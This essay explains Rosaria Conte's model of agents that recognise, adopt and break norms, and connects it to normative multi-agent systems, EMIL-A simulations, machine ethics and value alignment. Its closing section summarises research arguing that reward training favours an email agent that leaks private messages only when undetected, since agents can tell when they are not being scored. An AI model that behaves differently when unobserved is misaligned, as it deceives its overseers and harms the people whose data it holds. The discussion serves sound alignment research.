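# Rosaria Conte's theory of norm-following agents and its bearing on machine ethics and value alignment

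## Conte's model of an agent that follows norms

Rosaria Conte (1954–2016) was an Italian cognitive and social scientist who studied what goes on in the mind of an agent that follows a norm. A norm here is an obligation on a set of agents to do or refrain from an action, such as the custom of queuing or the law against theft. In Conte's account, an autonomous agent, human or artificial, comes to believe that a norm exists, decides whether to adopt it as a goal, and then decides whether to act on that goal. The account bears on whether AI developers should program in rules that a system cannot break or build a system that recognises rules and decides whether to adopt and follow them.

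Conte worked in Rome at the National Research Council (CNR), a public research body, where she founded and headed the Laboratory of Agent Based Social Simulation (LABSS). Researchers in this field program artificial agents, let them interact, and study the societies that result. She published about 160 articles and books, according to LABSS's profile, *Rosaria Conte*. *Rosaria Conte (1952-2016)* (2016), the European Social Simulation Association's (ESSA) death notice for its former president, credits her with a "dramatic influence" on the field from the late 1980s on. It gives her birth year as 1952, two years earlier than the LABSS profile does. Her main collaborators on norms were the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, the computer scientist Frank Dignum and, in later years, Giulia Andrighetto.

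### Two incomplete views of norms

Conte held that a norm is at work only when people act as they do because they believe they have a duty to. If nobody makes phone calls in a railway coach, the passengers may believe that people in this coach have a duty to keep quiet. But they may also be asleep, copying one another, or afraid of a man by the door who glares at anyone who takes out a phone, and Conte counted none of these as a norm at work. In *Minding Norms*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2013) separate norms from both social conformism and giving in to threats, and they call conformity "only the tip of the normative iceberg". On a common view, by contrast, a norm is whatever the members of a group generally do. That view counts the silence as a norm whatever its cause, and it leaves out a speed limit that most drivers exceed, even though the limit remains in force.

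On the other view, a norm is a built-in constraint that removes actions from an agent's options. The railway company could get its quiet coach by installing a signal jammer. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz designed constraints of this kind for robots in 1995, which Christopher Frantz and Gabriella Pigozzi describe in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a special issue that Villata edited. Several robots share a square grid and must not collide. They can move only right in odd rows, left in even rows, down in odd columns and up in even columns. Further rules determine which robot goes first at a junction. The designer works out the rules beforehand, so the robots need little central coordination or negotiation.

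This works well as engineering. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) granted that conventions in the form of action constraints solve a collective problem, but objected that they do so without any social intelligence in the agents and at the expense of the agents' autonomy. A robot on the grid has no representation of the rule about odd rows, so it cannot judge that the rule does not fit a particular case, such as when backing up two squares would free a robot that has broken down.

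Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani make the same distinction in the Villata issue between "regimentation", which makes violation impossible, and sanctions, which leave it possible and respond to it afterwards. They too hold that regimentation reduces autonomy significantly, but they add that sanctions work only where the system can observe the violation. A designer therefore has a good reason to prefer regimentation where nobody can see who breaks a rule.

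Conte had used pre-set norms herself. In a 1995 simulation, which Frantz and Pigozzi also describe, she and Castelfranchi modeled a small society of food gatherers. "Strategic" agents attacked others who were carrying food, while "normative" agents respected possession. Populations of normative agents did better than populations of strategic ones. In mixed populations, the strategic agents did much better because they benefited from the others' restraint. This is evidence that a norm of possession can help a group as a whole but is open to exploitation. The simulation could not show how an agent comes to have such a norm, because the experimenters assigned it at the start.

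### Two questions and a shark

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum addressed that gap in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, which they presented at a Paris workshop in July 1998 (the proceedings came out in 1999, so some authors cite it under that year). They asked how agents acquire norms and how they can violate them. A theory of built-in constraints cannot explain either, because an agent with a built-in constraint never acquired the norm and cannot break it.

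One of their examples was a software assistant that acts for its user. If the designer makes it perfectly loyal, it will look after only the user's interests and treat its trading partners ruthlessly, because loyalty to one person gives it no reason to deal fairly with others. Conte recounts a similar case that had already occurred on the early web, where a number of CD stores banned a shopping agent called BargainFinder because its aims might not benefit any of them. She concluded that an assistant must look after its user and also be acceptable to the community in which it operates.

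In Conte's theory, an *agent* is a system that acts to achieve goals based on its beliefs. A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true, and it may be about the minds of other agents. A *goal* is a state of affairs the agent wants, and an *intention* is a goal it has chosen to pursue and is committed to acting on. An agent has *social autonomy* if it adopts another agent's goal only when it sees a reason of its own to do so. Others can influence its goals only by changing its beliefs, and it then reasons for itself about which goals to adopt.

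A norm guides such an agent's action only if the agent first forms a belief about the norm and then a goal to follow it, and the process can stop at any stage. Suppose a woman boards the quiet coach of a train, sees the sign, and notices a passenger hushing a child. She concludes that travellers in this coach must not make calls. That conclusion is a *normative belief*, and reaching it is *norm recognition*. She might stop there, as a tourist may know of a local dress code without feeling any concern with it. If she decides to follow the rule, she forms a *normative goal*: she wants to keep quiet because, and as long as, she believes the rule is in force. This decision is *norm adoption*, which the 1998 paper calls norm acceptance. Then her phone rings, and it is the hospital where her father is having surgery. She still has the goal of keeping quiet, but she also wants to hear the news.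 Letting the phone ring would be *norm compliance*, while answering would violate a norm she knows and has accepted.

Different mental states can produce the same behaviour. In a quiet coach, a passenger who likes silence is as quiet as one who is following the norm. But he will stay quiet if he moves to an ordinary coach, where the norm-follower would no longer have the normative goal of being quiet.

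The four criteria of *norm autonomy* come from this path. The agent can recognise a norm as a norm, decide whether to adopt it, decide whether to obey it, and hold others to it. The woman meets the fourth criterion when she asks a newcomer to take his call outside, which gives him evidence from which he can form his own normative belief. The grid robots meet none of the four, though they never break a rule. Conte and colleagues later implemented the path as an agent architecture, EMIL-A, with modules for recognition, adoption and compliance.

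### Norms that agents decide about

Computer scientists study such agents in a field called normative multi-agent systems (NorMAS). A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment, often with different goals. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define the field as the intersection of normative systems and multiagent systems. They justify the field on the grounds that norms are a key element of human social intelligence, and so may be essential for artificial agents that work with humans.

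Boella, Grossi and van der Torre (2008), in *NMAS TUTORIAL EASSS08*, quote a fuller definition from 2005, in which a normative multiagent system is one whose agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms" and whose normative system specifies how far the agents can modify the norms. The grid robots fall outside this definition because they neither represent the traffic rules nor decide anything about them. By the field's second international workshop, in 2007, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, saw researchers moving from a "legal" view to an "interactionist" one, which gives more weight to interaction among the agents themselves.

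The 2005 definition is close to Conte's position, but that alone does not show that it came from her. There is clearer evidence of her presence in the field, since *Description & Aim*, the Lorentz Center's programme page for the NorMAS 2013 workshop, lists her among the keynote speakers. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) draws explicitly on her work, citing the 1998 paper and presenting a formal model of agents that decide about norms.

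López y López and colleagues partly accept the objection that agents able to break norms will bring back the conflicts that norms exist to prevent, but they reply that norms also cause conflicts. A norm may clash with an agent's own goals or with another norm, and an agent may belong to two societies at once. A model therefore has to cover deliberate violation.

In their model each agent has motivations, which determine how important its various goals are. Before it joins a society it compares what membership would bring with what it would cost:

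imp(M, benefit(G, C)) ≥ imp(M, hinder(G, R))

Here M is the agent's motivations, G its goals, C what the society contributes to those goals, and R the responsibilities the society's norms impose. The function *benefit* selects the goals that C helps, *hinder* selects the goals that R obstructs, and *imp* measures how important a set of goals is. If the goals helped are at least as important as the goals obstructed, the agent joins the society and adopts its norms. For example, an agent that needs data from a private database agrees to the rules on confidentiality and copyright because it cannot get the data otherwise.

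Joining does not commit the agent to obey. When a norm becomes active, the agent weighs the goals that compliance would obstruct, those that a reward would serve, and those that a punishment would damage. If it obeys, it adds the norm's goal to its own and drops any goals that conflict with it. If it refuses, it accepts the consequences by dropping the goals that the punishment would block. The model is simple partly because it assumes that punishments and rewards always arrive. López y López and colleagues do not specify how an agent would calculate the importance of goals, although every decision depends on it, and they leave implementation to later work.

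López y López and colleagues disagree with Conte about one reason for rejecting a norm. Earlier work, including the 1998 paper, lists norms that an authority issues for its own personal interest among those an agent should reject. López y López and colleagues object that an agent will find this motive hard to detect and that the test is too strict in any case. A businessman founds a company to make a profit, and most of its rules serve that aim, but the employees adopt the rules because they want to keep their jobs. The objection seems right for firms and for most organisations that people join by choice, since people can adopt a norm for reasons that differ from the issuer's.

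### Machine ethics and value alignment

Two other research fields have an interest in agents of this kind. *Machine ethics* is the attempt to build machines that can take moral considerations into account in their decisions. *Value alignment* is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Many people use the names interchangeably, but in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish the fields by where researchers look for a standard. Researchers in machine ethics mostly start from moral philosophy and try to give an agent an ethical theory, such as Kant's or a version of utilitarianism, or the ability to pick out what is morally relevant in a situation. Alignment researchers tend to start from the fact that people disagree about such theories. They look for values that people share, or for a fair procedure to choose among them, and they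 use techniques such as training a language model on human ratings of its answers. Vishwanath and Slavkovik note that some projects claim to belong to both fields, and they think neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour. They also ask of machine ethics whether ethical behaviour can result from a constraint, a question that Conte could have asked.

Conte does not seem to have written about machine ethics or value alignment by name. CNR's *CONTE, ROSARIA*, a list of her books and edited volumes, has no title on either field, and no article of hers on them has been found. Later authors connected her work to these fields.

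Conte twice discussed problems close to value alignment. In the 1999 article, she considered personal assistants that go beyond their users' explicit requests, which she called "overhelp". Such an assistant has to judge what the user wants when preferences shift, or when a present wish conflicts with a longer-term interest. She observed that developers asked for more autonomy in these systems and then responded to the resulting problems by reducing it, although an assistant that consults its user at every step is of little use. She proposed an assistant that estimates its abilities realistically, checks its plans for harm to the user's other goals, and turns to the user when it cannot resolve a conflict alone.

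In the second text, *Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (2004), Conte and Paolucci call an agent responsible for a social harm if the agent had the power to prevent it, whether or not the agent caused it. They suggest that an artificial agent's relation to its designer or user may be somewhat like a child's relation to a parent, so that only the human is accountable for what the agent does to others. Later in the paper they propose attributing responsibility to automated systems as well, and they do not reconcile the two suggestions.

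Neither text gives a standard for telling good norms from bad ones, and the theory of norm autonomy is not meant to provide one. Conte described how an agent holds a norm, and an agent can recognise, adopt, obey and enforce a cruel norm by the same steps as a kind one. Even for responsibility, the standard comes from the group. Conte and Paolucci imagine a woman who discovers that her best friend's husband is having an affair. Whether she must answer for her friend's humiliation if she keeps silent depends on whether their society ranks reputation above marriage. They apply the same reasoning to a Nazi officer who kills thousands to fulfil a commitment to the army, and conclude that a "socially established higher-level responsibility" required him to break that commitment. Their conclusion depends on a community that ranks lives above orders, and the officer's own superiors did not rank them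 that way.

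## Learning norms from other agents instead of building them in

An agent that takes its standards from a community has to find out what that community requires. A designer can do this for the agent by hard-wiring the norms, as Conte and Castelfranchi did with their food gatherers. Balke, Cranefield and colleagues call this off-line design in *Simulation and NorMAS*. Norms can also come from a leader, or from an "entrepreneur" who thinks a norm would be good for society and recommends it to others. Their example is Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, who promoted the norm of treating wounded soldiers as neutrals. But many norms have no known author, and a newcomer can learn them only from what other people do and say.

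### Testing a command

In their 1998 paper, Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum described how an agent can test whether a command is a norm. Suppose a train conductor tells a passenger to take her bag off the next seat. The passenger first checks whether the command follows from a norm she already holds, such as that passengers on a full train must leave seats free for others. If it does, she can accept the command.

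If it does not, she considers whether the conductor is entitled to issue it. His authority is limited by matter (it covers luggage but not what she reads), context (the train but not the station café) and audience (passengers but not his own manager). Finally, she considers his motives. If he wants the seat for a nap, he is pursuing a private interest and she has no reason to treat his command as a norm. López y López and colleagues criticised this last test as too strict and too hard to apply.

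An agent with these tests can accept a norm after hearing it once, without seeing anyone obey it, and can reject one from a stranger who only sounds official. But it needs a good deal of prior knowledge, because it must already hold some norms to apply the first test and know who has authority over what to apply the second. The tests also suit laws and orders better than customs. Nobody with authority over queues issued the norm of queuing, for example, so a newcomer who looked for its issuer would find none.

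### EMIL-A's recognition module

EMIL-A, the architecture that Conte and colleagues built later in a European project on how new norms arise, can recognise norms that have no official issuer. Earlier architectures such as BOID (Beliefs-Obligations-Intentions-Desires) could represent obligations alongside an agent's desires. EMIL-A added a module for discovering norms, as Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) explain in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*. Lettieri and Pica (2025), in *From minds to law*, still consider it a weakness of many models that their agents often cannot tell whether an input is a norm.

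Each input to the module has four parts: the source (the agent that acts or sends a message), the action concerned, the type of input, and the observer who receives it. Only two of the five types can start recognition.

| Type of input | Example | Can it start recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Paul answers a question | No |
| Assertion | "When asked, Paul answers" | No |
| Request | "Could you answer when asked?" | No |
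| Deontic (a statement with "must", "must not" or "may") | "You must answer when asked" | Yes |
| Normative valuation | "It is impolite not to answer when asked" | Yes |

Suppose an agent called Ben joins a group and Anna tells him, "You must answer when asked." Ben's module first checks its long-term store of normative beliefs, the "normative board". If the norm is already there, the module updates its salience, which is how active and important Ben takes the norm to be in the group. If not, the module creates a *candidate* belief, "One must answer when asked", and holds it in working memory. Ben then watches whether people answer.

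The candidate becomes a normative belief only if enough people comply. Suppose, for illustration, that Ben's threshold is 65% and that an unconfirmed candidate expires after 20 rounds. After five questions, three people have answered, which is 60% and below the threshold. After ten, seven have answered, which is 70%. The module turns the candidate into a normative belief, places it on the board among the others in order of salience, and passes it to the module that decides whether to adopt the norm. If Ben had seen no more answers for 20 rounds, the candidate would have disappeared from working memory.

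Ben therefore needs to see both a prescription and compliance to recognize a norm. If he had seen ten people answer questions without anyone saying they should, he would have learned only a habit of the group. If Anna had insisted that people answer but everyone else ignored questions, he would have learned only what Anna wanted. This is how EMIL-A implements Conte's distinction between a norm and a regularity in behavior.

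Under the second requirement, however, an agent with a threshold of 65% that saw only 30% of drivers keep to a speed limit would never recognise the limit as a norm, no matter how many signs it read. An agent using the 1998 tests would accept the limit at once, because the state has authority over roads. An agent among people would probably need the tests of authority for laws and the threshold for customs.

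Balke and colleagues point out that each agent infers norms from its own observations, so two newcomers to the same group who meet different people may disagree about what is required. Newcomers may also meet liars. In *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, including Conte, credit EMIL with combining learning by doing, by observing and by communicating, but they leave lying for later work. The threshold gives some protection, because a lone liar cannot make a false norm look widely obeyed, but a group of liars who also obey it could.

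### Norm recognisers against imitators

An agent that copies the majority is much simpler than one with all this machinery, and it will often behave in the same way. To test whether the machinery is necessary, Conte's group ran both kinds of agent in the same simulated worlds.

In *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (2013), Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues placed agents in a highly fragmented social environment. The sociological modeller John Bradford, who later rebuilt the simulation, describes its design in *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*. Agents move among four social settings on their own schedules. Each setting offers two actions that are possible only there and one that is possible everywhere, such as standing in line. Imitators have no memory and do whatever most agents around them are doing. Norm recognisers exchange messages, watch one another and store norms.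 Once a recogniser has stored a norm for a setting, it follows that norm whatever the others do.

The imitators did not settle stably on one action, because each move to a new setting gave them a new majority to copy. The norm recognisers converged on the action that was possible in every setting.

In Bradford's version, an agent recognizes an action as a norm and stores it only if the share of agents seen doing it exceeds the agent's personal threshold and the accumulated strength of messages about it exceeds 1. Bradford sets each agent's threshold at random between 0 and 70%. When a message arrives, its strength is added to the square of the old total. For example, if the total is 0.5 and a message of strength 0.3 arrives, the new total is 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55, which is still too low. The total also falls a little at every step, so a norm that agents rarely mention is unlikely to be recognized.

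Bradford questions what the result means. It seems to depend on all the settings sharing one action, and Bradford asks whether it would hold if they shared none or many. The shared action is also an odd substitute for the local ones. People stand in line to buy a ticket or see a doctor, but in the simulation they stand in line instead of doing those things. Bradford observes that if everyone chose the shared action everywhere, there would no longer be separate settings.

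Another weakness of the comparison is that the recognisers have a memory and receive messages, while the imitators have neither, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from recognising norms. Imitators that remembered what others did in earlier settings would have made a fairer comparison. The simulation does show that agents who carry norms from one setting to the next can reach an agreement that agents who copy their present neighbours cannot.

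Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, studied what happens when a barrier suddenly stops agents from moving between settings. They report that the barrier made it easier for new norms to arise. Agents with the recognition module formed new normative beliefs "irrespective of the most frequent actions", which an agent that copies the majority cannot do by definition. A possible explanation comes from Bradford's numbers, in which an agent with a threshold of 20% can recognise a norm that only 30% of the others follow, provided that it hears enough messages about it.

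Cecconi and colleagues used a different test, in which agents move around a grid and paint the cells red, black or grey. Every agent has the goal of minimising interference with the colours already there and the goal of imitating its neighbours. Some agents can also recognise norms. They exchange messages such as "You must use grey", and they have the further goal of following the most salient norm. An agent calculates the interference that each colour would cause from the cells it can see:

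red = 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells

black = 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells

grey = 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

If an agent sees eight red cells, six black and six grey, red scores 16.5, black 20.5 and grey 10.5, so grey is the least disruptive choice. But if all twenty cells are red, red scores 0 and grey scores 15. Once the world is all red, it therefore tends to stay red, even though grey clashes less with the other colours.

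Cecconi and colleagues ran each condition thirty times with different shares of norm-recognising agents. Without any such agents, the world always ended up in one colour, which could be red, black or grey. With them, more cells ended up grey, and the number of runs that ended in two colours, one of them always grey, rose in proportion to these agents' share. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but does not ensure that the result is socially desirable. This matters little when either solution will do, as with driving on the left or the right, but more when one solution is better than the others.

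The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion well, since the imitators did sometimes settle on red or black. There is less support for the second half, that norm recognition leads to better results, because the messages could prescribe any of the three colours and Cecconi and colleagues do not explain why recognition favoured grey. Their agents also ran a simplified EMIL-A, in which the recognition module alone drove decisions. The agents had no separate step for rejecting a norm they had recognised, so the experiment did not test the part of Conte's theory in which agents choose whether to accept a norm.

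### Learned norms in machine ethics

Both the colour-painters and the agents in the four settings choose among three actions, and the messages they receive are already sorted by type. A robot in a hospital or a home has neither advantage. It would need ways to represent norms, organise them, learn them and communicate about them. EMIL-A has a version of each. It represents a norm as a belief that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain situation. But it organises norms in little more than a list ordered by salience. When a person walks from a library into a bar, the change of place brings a different set of norms to mind, and a robot would need something similar.

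Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus's *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021) presents a system that learns norms from ordinary written language, so that people without technical training can teach it. Like Conte, Olson and Forbus hold that an agent must distinguish what is normal from what is normative and be able to learn both. They add a method for deriving norms from sentences. EMIL-A is given the information that "It is impolite not to answer" is a valuation and "When asked, Paul answers" an assertion, whereas a system that reads natural language has to work this out. Andrighetto and colleagues had similarly suggested bringing humans into simulations so that software agents could learn norms from them.

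Hard-coded rules have advantages over learned ones. A designer can inspect them before the machine goes into use, and a malicious user cannot persuade the machine to abandon them. But nobody can list the customs of every workplace and family in advance, and even a complete list would need constant revision. The case for learning is therefore strongest for conventions, because they vary from place to place and a machine's mistakes about them do little harm. It is weaker for serious matters, where a society may teach the wrong thing.

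### When society is wrong

Olson argues that an agent taught only by society is right only by luck, because it has no way of noticing if its teachers are cruel. This objection applies to EMIL-A. In a town where people say "You must not serve foreigners" and 90% of shopkeepers comply, the module will form the belief that a norm forbids serving foreigners.

The 1998 tests would not help much. If the town council issued the rule, it may have authority over shops, and its members may sincerely believe that they are acting for the public good. The motive test excludes selfish issuers, but much cruelty is not selfish. An agent that learns everything from society also learns from society who has authority. Admittedly, hard-coding also depends on luck, since an agent with built-in rules is right only if its designer was. But people can at least question a designer about a short list of rules before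 relying on them.

In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) object to the assumption that norms represent good behaviour which robots should learn. The troubles are biased norms, paternalism, tyrannies of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norm change caused by technology itself. Conte's tests of authority and motive would address only some of these. The motive test would exclude a biased norm that someone promotes for private gain, but most biased norms have no single author whose motives an agent could examine. Asking whom a norm addresses offers some protection against a tyrannical majority, since a robot would not apply a religion's dress code to non-members if the code binds only members. This protection fails when the majority claims authority over the minority as well.

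*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think others accept it. A robot would hear the norm prescribed, see people comply and conclude that the norm is in force. Its own compliance would then give everyone else another reason to think so. Such mistakes about other people can have serious effects. Cecconi and colleagues cite a six-year study at the University of Virginia, in which Turner and colleagues gave students accurate information about how much others on campus drank. The harmful consequences of drinking fell dramatically. EMIL-A has no comparable source of correction, because it records only what agents do and say, not what they privately think.

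EMIL-A does slightly better with outdated norms. A candidate norm that nobody follows any longer will expire before it becomes a belief. But stored norms have no expiry time, and in an early version of EMIL-A their salience could only rise, so the agent could never notice that a norm was dying out. When technology changes norms, robots that learn from one another's behaviour could also keep an old norm alive after people have dropped it. The four-part input might help here because it records the source of each action, so a designer could have the module count only humans towards the threshold.

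Olson and Forbus offer a more general remedy in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023). They gave a norm-learning system built-in moral prohibitions and rules for inferring what is obligatory or forbidden, then trained it on hostile teaching. They based their test questions on a questionnaire from moral development research that examines whether someone can reach a moral conclusion despite contrary testimony from others. The system still judged the moral cases correctly and could still learn conventions.

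This answers part of Olson's objection, because the system no longer depends entirely on its teachers. The axioms work similarly to Conte's first test, in which an agent compares a new norm with those it already holds, but they also give the agent grounds to reject a norm that conflicts with them. Someone still has to choose the axioms well, and they can help only in the cases they cover. A prohibition on harm may be enough to reject a norm of beating children, but it may not be enough to reject the shopkeepers' rule unless the system also understands that refusing to serve someone is a harm.

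## Adopting, obeying and breaking a norm

A shopkeeper who recognises his town's norm against serving foreigners may still serve them, because he has yet to decide whether to adopt the norm and whether to obey it.

### The adoption rule

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum gave a rule for adoption in their 1998 paper, as formula 12. In simplified notation:

N-GOALₓ(q) → BELₓ(OBL(q)) ∧ BELₓ(INSTR(q, p)) ∧ GOALₓ(p)

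Here x is the agent, q is what the norm prescribes, and p is something else the agent wants. N-GOAL means a normative goal, BEL a belief, and OBL an obligation. INSTR(q, p) means that doing q helps bring about p. In words, an agent adopts a norm only if it believes that the norm exists and that fulfilling it serves a goal it already has.

Believing that a norm exists is never enough to make these agents adopt it, because they have social autonomy. If an agent adopted every norm it recognised, anyone who could convince it that a norm existed could control its goals. A driver who learns that the law requires her to stop at red lights still needs a reason of her own to stop, such as keeping her licence or not hitting anyone.

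A person may obey a norm for a different reason than the lawmaker had for making it. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, gives the example of a mother who wants to prevent tooth decay and tells her child to brush his teeth every evening. The child knows nothing about decay and brushes to make her happy. Castelfranchi thinks the same is often true of governments and citizens, and that this is partly unavoidable because citizens cannot understand the purpose of every rule.

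Castelfranchi holds that people ideally obey a norm because they recognise its authority, and that obeying to avoid a penalty is "sub-ideal". He rejects the view that people follow norms only for what they can get out of them, which Formula 12 may seem to imply. His position is compatible with the formula if p can be the goal of respecting norms. But the formula then explains less, because it takes for granted the goal that mostly explains why people obey.

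### A driver at a red light

Suppose a driver called Marta moves to a new city. She knows that drivers there must stop at red lights, and she needs her licence for work, so she adopts the norm.

At three in the morning Marta reaches a red light at an empty junction. Crossing would get her home sooner. Conte and her co-authors list respect for norms, guilt, harm to the common interest, and punishment as factors that weigh against a violation. The risk of a fine is small at that hour, but Marta thinks people should keep to the rules and would feel bad about crossing, so she waits.

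They also give four reasons why an agent may not comply with a norm, and each could arise at the same light:

- **A more urgent goal.** Marta's passenger is bleeding badly and the hospital is across the junction.
- **A conflicting norm.** An ambulance comes up behind her, and drivers must clear the way for ambulances.
- **The norm does not apply.** A police officer is directing traffic and waves her through.
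- **Impossibility.** She brakes, but the car slides over the line on ice.

Only the first two are deliberate violations. In the ambulance case, Marta has adopted both norms and can let the ambulance pass only by rolling over the stop line. She checks that nobody is crossing and moves forward. She has broken the red-light norm without giving it up, because she will stop at the next light and would still criticise a driver who ran it to save time. As Castelfranchi puts it, an agent can refuse to do what a norm requires but cannot cancel the duty.

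### Why an agent should be able to break a norm

Conte and her co-authors wanted agents to be able to violate norms mainly because norms can conflict. A self-driving car might have two built-in constraints, never to cross a red light and never to block an ambulance. If an ambulance comes up behind it at a red light on a single-lane road, waiting breaks one constraint and moving breaks the other, so the car has no permitted option. Its designer could rank the constraints and put ambulances first, but that ranking would be wrong if a pedestrian were on the crossing, and a designer can only rank the conflicts he foresees. An agent that can violate either norm can decide which one to break based on the situation it is in.

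Castelfranchi also argues on conceptual grounds that something is a norm only if agents can violate it. We blame people for a violation because we assume they could have acted differently and could have understood the consequences. By the same reasoning, a car that cannot cross a red light deserves no credit for stopping. He adds that norms also give people goals they would not otherwise have had, as well as ruling actions out.

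The conceptual argument should not trouble an engineer much, since a car maker may not care whether the car is truly following a norm as long as it stops. The argument from conflicts is stronger, because in some conflicts the constrained car will do the wrong thing or nothing at all.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Machine ethics has a similar distinction. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) calls an agent *implicitly* ethical if it meets our expectations because it cannot violate them. An *explicitly* ethical agent judges for itself whether actions are permissible. It may be able to resolve conflicts between norms, and it can sometimes break a norm for a larger ethical aim. The paper's example is an autonomous car that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. The paper does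 not cite Conte, but its explicit agent resembles her norm-autonomous one.

Their formal definitions turn on what counts as a malfunction. Let A be the actions open to a machine, G the ones that are ethically permitted, and C the ones that would show the machine to be defective. For an implicit agent, every forbidden action is a defect:

A \ G = C

For an explicit agent, at least one forbidden action is not a defect:

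(A \ G) \ C ≠ ∅

No machine can satisfy both conditions in the same situation. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, whereas an explicit agent can do wrong while working as designed.

Conte identified such an agent by its beliefs and goals. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues instead want a test that an outside observer can apply, because the inner workings of complex machines are hard to inspect and because different ethical theories can recommend the same action. A machine passes their test if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always act ethically.

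The lack of a guarantee is also the best argument for built-in constraints. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, customers know what they are buying, and ordinary product liability applies if the robot does so anyway. With an explicit agent, the maker can promise only that the robot will take certain things into account. If the child falls, a court has to decide whether the robot had a good excuse, and current liability law is poorly suited to that question.

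Dyrkolbotn and colleagues still doubt that society can rely on implicit agents alone. They argue that the most important norms are vague and depend on context, so somebody has to interpret them, and that ruling out unpredictable behaviour would require tight limits on machine learning. Their argument still allows for constraints in simple surroundings where the designer knows which actions to exclude, as with robots on a grid.

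### Internalisation

Marta weighed up reasons at the empty junction, and a driver who does this every night may eventually find a reason to cross. Internalisation makes compliance more robust because the agent wants what the norm prescribes, either for its own sake or to serve the agent's own ends, and needs no outside sanctions. A driver who has internalised the norm stops because she wants to. Formula 14 of the 1998 paper represents this as an ordinary goal, GOALₓ(q), whereas formula 12 gave the agent a normative goal.

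According to Castelfranchi, societies try to bring this about because internal control takes fewer resources and is more certain than surveillance. People can hide a violation from the police but hardly from themselves. He finds it paradoxical that societies use punishment to teach people to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

By 2015 Conte's group had extended EMIL-A into EMIL-I-A, an agent that can internalise norms. They distinguished three depths of internalisation, of which EMIL-I-A covers only the shallowest. At this depth, the agent treats compliance as an end in itself, and guilt and pride replace outside enforcement. At the second, the norm becomes a personal preference, as when someone gives up meat on principle and comes to dislike the taste. At the deepest, compliance is automatic, like braking at a red light.

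The agent tracks each norm's salience on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. Salience rises most when the agent itself complies, hears someone invoke the norm, or sees a sanction, meaning a punishment with a message that the offender broke a norm (each weighted 0.99). Seeing others comply, or seeing a punishment without a message, has a weight of 0.33. Salience falls when the agent breaks the norm (0.99) or sees violators go unpunished (0.66). Once a norm's salience reaches 1 and the agent's cost-benefit calculation has given the same answer ten times in a row, the agent internalises the norm and stops calculating. It resumes if the norm's salience drops to 0 and a rival norm becomes more salient.

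The group tested this with 50 agents that requested computing services from one another for 20,000 steps, averaging the results over 25 runs. Providing a service kept the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent did best by taking services and never giving any. Two norms were available: always share, or share only when the service will be of high quality. The group compared EMIL-I-A agents with agents that learned from experience which actions benefited them most and had no concept of a norm.

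Conditions changed during the runs. Before step 2,000, a provider could serve any number of clients well, and afterwards at most three. After step 5,000, agents were satisfied with poor service, and after step 15,000 they again wanted good service. When all the agents were internalisers, they switched to the norm that suited each phase. In mixed populations, the number of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers.

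That result doesn't isolate the effect of internalisation, because the payoff learners also never punished anyone and the internalisers knew both norms from the start. A comparison with ordinary EMIL-A agents, which recognise norms but keep calculating, would have done so. The starting knowledge clearly mattered, since in another experiment the population never came to recognise the norms when nobody knew them at first, but did when only 10% knew them.

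The agents could also break a norm they had internalised. The designers gave emergencies a salience, and an agent broke the norm if the emergency's salience was higher than the norm's. This worked when emergencies were rare. But other agents recorded each justified violation as an unpunished one, which lowered the norm's salience, and after too many emergencies they stopped treating the norm as internalised. People will need a way to tell justified violations from ordinary ones if they are to accept machines that sometimes break rules for good reasons.

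### Where the goals come from

An EMIL-I-A agent first complies with a norm because its goal is to avoid punishment. Until it internalises the norm, the agent breaks it whenever it estimates the chance of punishment at 30% or less. The designers set both the goal and the threshold.

This is a serious limitation for value alignment. Under formula 12, compliance depends on goals that the agent already has. An AI assistant whose only goal is to finish its tasks will adopt a norm of confidentiality only if keeping secrets helps it finish them. Developers would also want it to care about people's privacy, but Conte's theory does not explain how to give an agent a good goal that it lacks. Developers currently try to do this through training.

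### Norms as prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward-based training cannot instil norms. They do not cite Conte, but their argument can be read as a claim about which goals such training supplies for p in formula 12.

One argument starts from the premise that reward-based training works only by making behaviour that earns more reward more likely. A reward can therefore represent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, and an agent will break the norm if the gain is large enough. Training also penalises only the violations that are detected.

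Their example is an email agent that negotiates deals and must not reveal private messages. One version of the agent never leaks, and another leaks only when nobody would notice. If training would catch a leak, neither version leaks and both earn the same reward. If training would miss the leak and leaking is the only way to close a deal, the second version closes the deal and earns more. Training therefore favours the second version, and the advantage grows with the reward for finishing the task. After deployment, nobody scores most of what agents do, and agents can often tell when they are not being scored.

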